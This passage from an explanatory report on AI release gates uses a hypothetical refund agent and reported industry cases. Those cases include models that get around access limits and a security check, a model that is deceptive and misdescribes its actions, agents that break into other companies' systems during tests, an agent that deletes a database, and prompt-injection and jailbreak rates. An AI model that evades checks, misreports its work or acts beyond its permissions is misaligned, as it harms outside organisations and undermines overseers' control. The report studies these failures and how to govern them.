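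| Release narrowed | What the agent may not do, the software that prevents it, and a test of that software | The blocker, for the excluded part |
| Risk accepted | The failed result, the largest possible loss, who accepted it and why, and an end date | The fault |
| Condition rewritten | The old and new wording, the reason, who approved the change, and the result under both versions | Perhaps an agent that would have failed before |

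Narrowing often takes the least work, but it can make the evidence look better than it is. If about 2,400 of the test payments were for scanned parcels and two of those were wrong, the retailer could claim an error rate below about 0.26%. But it chose that group after seeing where the errors fell, so it should confirm the figure on new requests.

Rewriting is the hardest to judge because a condition can really be wrong, for example if it demands fewer errors than the retailer's own staff make. But a team that has just missed its target has every reason to go looking for such an argument. The retailer can apply the new wording only to versions submitted after the change. If it wants to release the current version anyway, the chief operating officer should sign a waiver. A waiver ends on a fixed date, while a looser condition lasts until someone thinks to tighten it. (An organisation that renews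 its waivers out of habit loses this advantage.)

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company closed a gate on one of its models and then partly reopened it. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI is the only source for what follows.

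OpenAI paused access to the model after it took unauthorised actions while a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It got around limits on its access to the outside world and, in another case, an automated security check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour.

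It then built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, which its models had been worse at. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the combination is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by putting the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and as of 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

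In terms of the four ways, OpenAI made its conditions stricter, judged that the model met them, and still kept the release narrow. Replaying real failures is a sensible test, but OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the monitor missed. It also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. An uneventful replay could mean that the model didn't attempt anything the monitor should catch.

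The severity ratings are also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and had no effect. If OpenAI rated the action by its result, the rating was lower only because the command happened to fail. The retailer should rate a near miss by the harm it would have done, so a refund that the customer wasn't owed still counts as a wrong payment if it fails only because the bank's server is down.

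### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do this, but because of the doubt it paused all internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

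It had also stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Smaller-scale work resumed first, under stricter controls. A large reinforcement learning run for future versions restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

That day OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that it could still release the model. The framework allows the release of a model with a dangerous ability if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI met this condition partly by limiting who could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to give access first to a small group of testers, and then to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

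This kind of narrowing is less complete than disconnecting a tool. The model everyone else gets still has the ability, and OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring to keep people from using it. By OpenAI's measurements, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. By contrast, when the retailer disconnects its archive of old orders, the agent can't retrieve anything from it, whatever a customer writes.

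The UK AI Security Institute published its less reassuring results on Astra on 28 September, after the release. Because evidence can arrive after a gate has opened, the retailer should name someone to read it and decide whether the approval still stands.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

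Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between the two in a statement quoted by Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The retailer has a smaller version of this problem. An agent that gives up at the first error message sends too many customers to staff, while one that never gives up may look for another way to pay a refund that the system has refused.

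This is the clearest public case of OpenAI withholding a finished model because of its behaviour. In 2025 the company promised to treat deception as a launch-blocking concern, and deception was among the reasons it gave for withholding this model. The case was easier than the GPT-4o update because the tests showed a problem, so nobody had to rely on testers' unease. The public evidence is thin and consists mainly of OpenAI's statements to journalists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

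OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted by the same organisation, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix its cause. He wants both evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests and independent oversight of such decisions.

A company may never need to lift a blocker like this one. OpenAI has since published safety reports for GPT-6.2. A developer can set aside a failed version as long as its replacement has to meet the same condition.

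### Anthropic's postponed releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei argues that AI's risks depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were below the standard it thought more capable models needed. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

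Several headlines merged these decisions with the separate six-week training delay. According to Scripps News, that delay moved the start of training from November to January. Amodei gave no such timetable for the paused releases in the passage Johnson quotes.

The release pause is closer to a proper blocker than the training delay, because the pause depends on the classifiers improving, while a six-week delay won't by itself make a model safer. Anthropic does plan to use the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. But Anthropic has not given a figure for the classifier standard, so if it resumes releases, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company relaxed the standard.

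The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original training date, the delay or its end. But it also reports that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The scope of the release pause is also unclear, because Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Either the pause started after that, or Anthropic doesn't count such updates as new frontier models.

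Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. The three organisations may be able to check whether the classifiers have improved, but Anthropic still decides whether to resume releases.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic has published more figures about its browser extension, which it opened to users in stages. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* covers the first stage, and its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* covers the most recent. All the success rates come from Anthropic.

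| Date | Who could use it | Successful prompt injections, with safeguards | Site restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2%, in 123 test cases | Financial services, adult content and pirated content blocked |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4%, against an attacker that adapts (Claude Opus 4.5) | None listed in the announcement |
| By November 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | Under 0.08%, against a mix of known attack techniques (Claude Opus 4.8) | Adult and known pirated content blocked, and financial sites only with the user's permission |

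The rates come from different tests, so the fall from 11.2% to under 0.08% doesn't measure how much safer the extension became. The November 2025 test allows a firmer comparison because Anthropic ran it with both the old and new safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The new safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 7.6% to 1.4% with Opus 4.5, and from 10.7% to 2.0% with the older Sonnet 4. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 under the old safeguards lowered the rate much less, from 10.7% to 7.6%, so the safeguards account for most of the improvement at that stage.

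During the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Three months later it judged 1.4% low enough for all Max subscribers, while acknowledging that a rate of 1% was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic had not set a figure beforehand, so nobody can show whether 1.4% met its condition. Willison had suggested a much stricter condition when the pilot began, writing that he could hardly imagine such a product being a good idea without completely reliable protection. Under that condition Anthropic could not have opened the extension to anyone, and it says the risk is still not zero.

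Anthropic expanded the agent's site access and autonomy as well as its user base, so a gate based only on user numbers would not have covered two of the changes. Financial sites had been blocked but became available with permission, although the company still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. In the pilot, users confirmed high-risk actions by default, and skipping confirmation was an experimental option. By November 2026, the main version of the side panel approved actions automatically by default, with software screening each one and stopping those that looked unsafe.

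The pilot users were also unusual, because Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with the agent acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This limited the harm a mistake could do, but it made the pilot weaker evidence of how the extension would work for someone with a bank account open in another tab.

### The retailer's pilot

The retailer opens stage C with a pilot in which the agent pays at most 20 refunds a day. After 14 days it has paid 280. Staff have spent five minutes checking each one, about 23 hours in total, and found no errors.

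By the rule of three, 280 error-free refunds support an error rate below about 1.1%. At the full volume of 2,000 refunds a day, that rate would allow about 21 wrong refunds a day, twice the retailer's limit of 0.5%. Even an error-free pilot therefore can't justify full volume by itself. The earlier test on 3,000 past requests gives a tighter bound, but only live refunds can show whether customers still behave as they did then.

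The same calculation helps the retailer choose the next step. If the agent pays $v$ refunds a day for $d$ days without an error, and the retailer then raises the volume to $v'$, the number of wrong refunds a day could be as high as

$$\frac{3}{v d} \times v' = \frac{3}{d} \times \frac{v'}{v}$$

After a clean pilot, the number of wrong refunds that could still occur each day depends only on the length of the pilot and the size of the increase. After 14 clean days, a hundredfold increase could still mean up to about 21 wrong refunds a day, while a tenfold increase, to 200 refunds a day, could mean about two. Three clean days at 200 a day would then add 600 refunds, enough to support an error rate below 0.5%. A full week would also cover the weekend.

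During the extra step, staff still handle the other 1,800 requests a day, which takes 150 hours and costs about €3,000 at €20 an hour. Twenty-one wrong refunds at €40 each would cost only €840. If ordinary mistakes were the only concern, the retailer would save money by going straight to full volume, even at the highest error rate consistent with the pilot's results.

The extra step is meant to limit losses from an attack. Going straight to full volume would raise the most an attacker could take in a day from €1,000 to €100,000, while the intermediate step would limit it to €10,000. Three days at that step cost about €9,000, which is worthwhile if there is at least a one in ten chance that they reveal an attack that would otherwise take the full €100,000. The clean pilot provides almost no evidence about that chance, because an attacker who has found a weakness may wait until it is worth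 more. The chief operating officer therefore has to accept the residual risk again each time the limit rises.

The retailer also shouldn't require the agent to make no mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would process 280 refunds without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. If the retailer allows up to three wrong refunds, that agent passes about 95% of the time, while one with an error rate of 3% passes about 3% of the time. With this limit, the pilot is good at detecting an agent that performs much worse with live customers than in the tests. The retailer has to set the limit before the first refund and restart the count if engineers make a substantial change during the pilot.

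Staff discover some errors late, such as when a parcel that a customer reported lost turns up a week later. The approval lasts 30 days, so the agent can keep paying 20 refunds a day for the remaining 16 days while staff wait for such errors to appear.

### What closes the gate again

The payments manager's signature covers only one version of the agent in one set of circumstances. The retailer should write down beforehand which changes end the approval and what access the agent keeps until it is approved again.

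| Trigger | Example at the retailer | Access until it is resolved | What reopens the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A customer manipulates the agent into paying a refund that isn't due | Stage B | A repair, a replay of the incident and new tests based on it |
| New model | The supplier retires the current model | The old model keeps the refund tool until it is withdrawn, and the new one starts at stage B | All the stage C tests, then a new pilot |
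| Changed tool | The courier rewrites the description of its tracking tool | Everything except that tool and actions that depend on it | Tests of the tool and of sequences that include it |
| Expired waiver | Nobody renews the acceptance of ten errors in 3,000 | Whatever the agent could do without the waiver | A passed test or a new decision |
| Failed rollback test | Switching off refunds takes 40 minutes instead of ten | The previous, smaller volume | A successful timed drill |

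The retailer has to decide how much to close after an incident. After the network incident of 20 September, OpenAI halted work on other models as well as the one involved. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Stopping other models made sense because the gap was in the network restrictions, and another model might have found it too. Likewise, the retailer should stop every agent that uses its payment system if that system has a fault, but it need only stop one agent if the problem is a badly worded instruction to that agent.

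Outsiders may find the problem first. TechRadar reports that Koi Security discovered a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which treated any page on Anthropic's claude.ai domain as safe. A bug in one part of that domain let attackers run their own code, and users could lose data with almost no action of their own. Testing the model's resistance to prompt injection would not have shown that the extension trusted the wrong pages. The retailer needs a published address for such reports and someone on duty with the authority to switch off refunds as soon as a credible one arrives.

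A new model should close the gate even if the supplier describes it as an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its limits, and a retailer that upgraded automatically would have received both changes. Suppliers also adjust a model's safeguards without changing its name. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep recalibrating the monitor that flags tasks in Astra. OpenAI says that when the monitor flags a task, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API, which a retailer would use, stops. The retailer should therefore test what happens to a refund that stops halfway.

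A failed rollback test is a reason to close the gate even if no customer has suffered and the agent is working well, because the decision to accept the remaining risk assumed that staff could stop the agent within ten minutes. If the payment system allows five €50 refunds a minute, a ten-minute attack costs about €2,500, and a 40-minute one costs about €10,000.

A rising error rate can also count as an incident if the retailer sets a threshold. At 200 refunds a day and an error rate of 0.5%, staff should find about one wrong refund a day. A rule that closes the gate after five wrong refunds in one day would cause a false alarm about once in nine months. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the same rule would close the gate on about 97% of days.

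Closing the gate creates more work for staff as the agent handles more requests. During the pilot, closing it sends 20 requests a day back to staff, which takes them less than two hours. At full volume it sends back 2,000 a day, which would take 21 full shifts, and managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The retailer should therefore agree on the triggers for closing before the agent takes on more work.

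The agent shouldn't return straight to full volume after a serious incident. OpenAI restored only limited access to its long-running model, and the retailer could restart at 20 refunds a day. If the repair changed the agent substantially, the thousands of correct refunds the old version paid no longer count towards the new one's error rate.

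## How do gates come to exist only on paper?

The retailer's gate now has written conditions, named owners, a payment system that blocks unapproved refunds and a list of events that close the gate again. The gate can stop working, often without anyone deciding to abolish it, while the documents still describe all of this.

Most of the cases below come from AI laboratories, partly because they publish their rules, which outsiders can compare with what happened. It is much harder to tell when a company that publishes nothing has broken its word. The cases below that rest on disputed testimony or unnamed insiders deserve less weight than those the companies have confirmed.

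### Going around the gate

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee that approved changes to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a book excerpt in which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, relying on insiders, describes two occasions when that approval was missing. In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.

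If the account is right, no software enforced the committee's decision by blocking the test. Microsoft had the model and could run it. The retailer would have the same gap if a foreign subsidiary ran a copy of the support agent with its own payment account, because the retailer's credential service protects only the retailer's payment system.

The disputed approvals are a different problem. The board heard about them from the chief executive, who had an interest in the launch, although it could have read the committee's own record.

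*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a later allegation about another safety body. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her sworn, first-hand testimony is better evidence than an unnamed insider's account, but it is still one side's version, and she now runs another AI company.

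She gave this testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's founding mission as a nonprofit. Altman rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest and testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Musk's lawyer put board members' accusations to him, he mostly asked to be directed to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit, so the verdict doesn't establish who was right about the safety reviews.

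A claim like "legal says we don't need the review" is easy to make and awkward to check, especially when it comes from the boss. At the retailer, the product lead might tell the payments manager that the lawyers consider a pilot of 20 refunds a day too small to need approval. If the credential service issues refund tokens only for a signed record, a spoken exemption can't produce one, whether or not the claim is true. Any real exemption should go into the record in the lawyers' own words.

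The OpenAI case also suggests how hard it can be for a board to act against a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and cited his honesty and his resistance to oversight, so the missing approvals alone can't explain the dismissal. The directors failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. He soon returned, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Under the company's rules, the board can still reverse the chief executive's decisions, but directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to use that power.

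### Fixing the date first

In 2024 The Decoder covered a report that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI representative, quoted in the Sun Journal, acknowledged that the company had known the timing would be tight. In April he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the evaluations found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

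The representative said that the team had the full support of top executives and began dry runs a few weeks before the launch date. The team spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lining up human evaluators in several cities so that everyone could start "the moment we have the model". By this account, OpenAI had set the launch date before its testers received the version they were supposed to judge.

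The fallback plan is a serious answer to the criticism because it left open which version would go out on the chosen date, so the testers could still stop the new one. But it depended on the testers finding something alarming, and they find less in a shorter search. If a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault on any working day, its chance of finding that fault is 41% in five days and 96% in thirty. A short test therefore makes the model look safer and the fallback less likely to be used.

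The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was acting recklessly or its management thought concerns about current models were exaggerated. It noted that in 2019 OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that two students matched the model's performance a few months later. Managers who believe a test is unnecessary can remove it from the conditions and give their reasons. If they keep the test but leave no time for it, customers and staff will go on relying on a check that nobody has done properly.

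In 2025, some researchers inside OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying the company no longer tested models rigorously for risks such as helping to create biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of AI developers, "they're all in a rush". These are insiders' opinions, and a shorter testing period doesn't prove that the tests got worse, since software can sometimes do in an afternoon what used to take people a week. To judge the complaint, an outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped and which it had automated.

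The retailer can protect its tests by setting the launch date from the day engineers deliver the finished version. If the refund tests take ten working days, the earliest launch is ten working days after delivery, even if that misses the planned date. If marketing has already promised "refunds within minutes from 1 October", the retailer can keep the promise by putting more staff on refunds and leaving the agent at stage B.

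### Wording that lets the company judge itself

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first launch the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group also accused OpenAI of breaking a recent California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks.

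OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

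OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out sabotage. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied instead on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that this evidence couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

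OpenAI decided both halves of the condition itself, and it handled uncertainty differently in each. It said in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it made the cautious choice and treated the model as High. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it treated the model as below the threshold, so the extra safeguards didn't apply.

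Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This second criticism is stronger, because a clarification issued with the product it exempts looks like an excuse even when it is correct. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the violation remains an allegation.

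The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved, which OpenAI was using internally, looked "awfully like" it met the framework's definition of Critical, the level above High. The framework requires certain safeguards before development of a Critical model can continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported it. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached Critical, but this doesn't settle how it should have classified the July model.

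The retailer could have the same dispute over a condition such as "staff approve refunds when the agent handles unusual claims and acts without supervision". After a bad month, the product team might say that somebody read a sample of the conversations every Friday, so the agent was never unsupervised. The retailer can reduce the risk by listing examples under each condition, including some borderline cases. It can also adopt a rule that the stricter reading applies until the gate owner changes the text, which gives the product team a reason to report unclear wording before a launch.

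### Changing or waiving the rule

A company can also keep a gate but change its requirements. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy as updated that month did not publicly define level 4.

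Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures. The company later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require level 4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy didn't include in detail.

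Anthropic may have had good reasons to reorganise its levels, since nobody writing in 2023 had handled such a model. But the way it disclosed the change was easy to miss. The main version history didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, although a line-by-line record of the edits, linked from the same page, did. Obsolete clarified this only after publishing its article.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy makes an exception based on competitors' releases, because Anthropic argues that stopping alone would do little to reduce total global risk. OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since April 2025.

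OpenAI's clause is less of a rule change, because it was public before OpenAI had a reason to use it. But both policies make a company's gate depend on what its competitors do. If two developers have such clauses, each may sincerely cite the other's latest release as a reason to go ahead. The argument about total risk is also hardest to check when it matters most, because a company losing customers to a rival has to estimate how much harm its own model would add.

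The Associated Press reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that regulation should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. His company, Anthropic, had dropped a similar pledge nine months earlier. Dropping the pledge and proposing the regulation are compatible if he thinks a pause works only when every developer has to observe it. Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks though no pledge required it to, so a company may act more cautiously than its rules require.

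Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Eadicicco. This is much easier to apply than a promise of adequate safeguards, because staff don't have to decide what "adequate" means. They could still argue about when training ended, and the wait does no good unless somebody uses it to look for problems.

A rule can also stay as written while managers waive it every time. In 1985 NASA's booster managers placed a launch constraint on the space shuttle after hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. It meant the shuttle shouldn't fly until they had dealt with the problem. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the manager responsible for the boosters had waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know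 about the constraint or the waivers. The manager told the commission that a constraint required managers to review the evidence before each flight and decide whether their earlier reasoning still held. On 28 January 1986 a booster seal failed on Challenger and seven astronauts died. Each safe flight had probably made the next waiver easier to sign, much as users come to approve an agent's requests by habit. But six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

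### A gate on the model but not on its set-up

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the announcements.

| Date announced | Company | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its AI had entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw |
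| 30 July | Anthropic | A review of 141,000 evaluation runs found that Claude had hacked three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | A "misconfiguration" during testing by the security company Irregular had given its Muse model internet access, and the model hacked another company |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, after guessing passwords or finding credentials in a public repository |

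The companies confirmed these cases. KTVU also lists an attempted attack on a Canadian government website. Transluce, the research lab that reported it, said the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

A release gate usually protects customers, so it comes after testing. In these cases, the harm came from the tests meant to supply evidence for the gate. Tests of hacking ability encourage a model to attack, and only the surrounding network keeps the attack away from real targets. If that network is misconfigured, a gate at the public launch does nothing to contain the model during testing. OpenAI's case differed somewhat from Meta's, because an unknown flaw can defeat a set-up even when it is configured as planned.

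Checking a sample of test records probably wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's problem. If each of the three break-ins took a single run, a reviewer reading 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment takes a minute and would expose an open connection. Google disclosed its break-ins only after a Wall Street Journal inquiry, so outsiders can't assume companies announce such faults as soon as they find them.

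The retailer runs its 3,000 refund tests against a simulated payment system. If one line in a settings file still pointed to the live system, the tests could pay out €150,000. Engineers can first run a single refund to an account the retailer owns and check that no money arrives before starting the other 2,999. The test environment should also have credentials that the live payment system rejects.

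Customers can also create new set-ups after a launch. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.3-Codex decide for each project which websites the agent may visit, and warns that internet access brings risks such as prompt injection and leaked credentials. OpenAI's pre-release review can't cover every set-up that customers choose, so a set-up has no gate if the customer assumes OpenAI has checked it and doesn't check it themselves.

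### What developers publish about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools that businesses use to build their own agents. They recorded 45 kinds of information about each from public sources and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

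| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

Half of the agents refer to a safety framework, but at most five come with published internal results, so at least ten have a framework and no public results. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern a weak form of "safety-washing", in which the principles stay general and developers choose which evidence to release.

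Gaps were most common for business platforms, where 66% of the safety-related entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. One reason may be that nobody controls the whole system. HubSpot, for example, supplies the Breeze platform, and its customers configure the agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot had a security company test the platform but published no methods or results. A retailer that bought such an agent might think HubSpot had tested how it handles refunds, while HubSpot expected the retailer to do that.

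An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer has no gate. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they could find no public information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. They relied only on companies' replies and public documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed internal tests. They recorded information about the agent but not its underlying model, so a developer could have published extensive tests of the model and still have an empty entry. The index is current to 31 December 2025, and some companies may have published more since.

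Silence is still weak evidence that a developer lacks a working gate. Suppose half of all developers have a working gate, and 30% of those publish safety results, compared with 5% of the others. If a developer publishes nothing, the chance that it has a working gate falls from 50% to about 42%. If it does publish, the chance rises to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but an outsider can learn little from silence whenever most developers with working gates also stay silent.

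Publishing test results also has limits, because a developer can release a long table of results entirely from tests that could never have stopped the launch. OpenAI's tests for deception, for example, could not have stopped its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Checks an outsider can make

A business customer, investor or journalist can learn more by asking about particular decisions than by reading a policy. For example, they can ask whether the gate has ever stopped a release. OpenAI can cite its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic can cite its pause on the general release of new advanced models.

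The number of refusals means little without the number of requests. If one version in ten deserves refusal, 20 in a row would still pass a strict gate about 12% of the time, but 50 in a row would pass only about 0.5% of the time. Teams may also withdraw weak versions before anyone refuses them, so an outsider needs to know how many releases the gate delayed or narrowed as well as how many it stopped.

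A refusal is more convincing if it costs the company money. Amodei wrote, in the essay that Eadicicco quotes, that Anthropic's setbacks in launching models have caused "costly delays". But the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, the Associated Press reports. One day's price can't show why they rose, though it suggests that a company can announce a delay without upsetting its shareholders.

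A gate can also exist only on paper because its owner can't withdraw access without someone else's cooperation. When Replit's agent deleted a database, the user had declared a freeze but had no way to enforce it. The index lists four autonomous agents with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms that only let customers stop all their agents at once. An owner will hesitate to stop a faulty refund agent if doing so also stops the one that answers delivery questions.

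An outsider can ask when somebody last withdrew an agent's access, who did it and how long it took. A customer with an account can also start a long, harmless task and press stop. This tests the stop button and may show whether actions already under way continue.

The last thing to ask for is a list of waivers, with the date, owner, expiry and number of renewals for each. Few companies will publish one, and many may not reply. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents in the index. A large customer can instead require the list in its contract. A few waivers that expired on time are a good sign, because they suggest that staff record exceptions and then deal with them. The number of renewals matters more than the number of waivers, because managers who renew a 30-day waiver eleven times have suspended the condition for 360 days.

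## What do laws and standards require?

Only a government can impose a release gate on a whole industry, though a large customer can write one into a contract. Most laws on AI releases so far apply to the few companies that train the largest models. Some of these laws require a company to hold back a model that fails a condition, while others only require it to publish how it makes release decisions. Organisations that deploy agents, such as the retailer, have fewer duties, and the guidance specific to agents is voluntary.

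### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with large-scale cyber attacks. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. For each of the main risks, a company that signs it has to:

- define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached
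- explain how it uses those tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable
- test the model, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of its abilities or somebody gets around the safeguards
- go ahead with development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable

If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must address them before it proceeds, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. The Code also suggests staged rollouts that start with vetted users and expand based on monitoring results.

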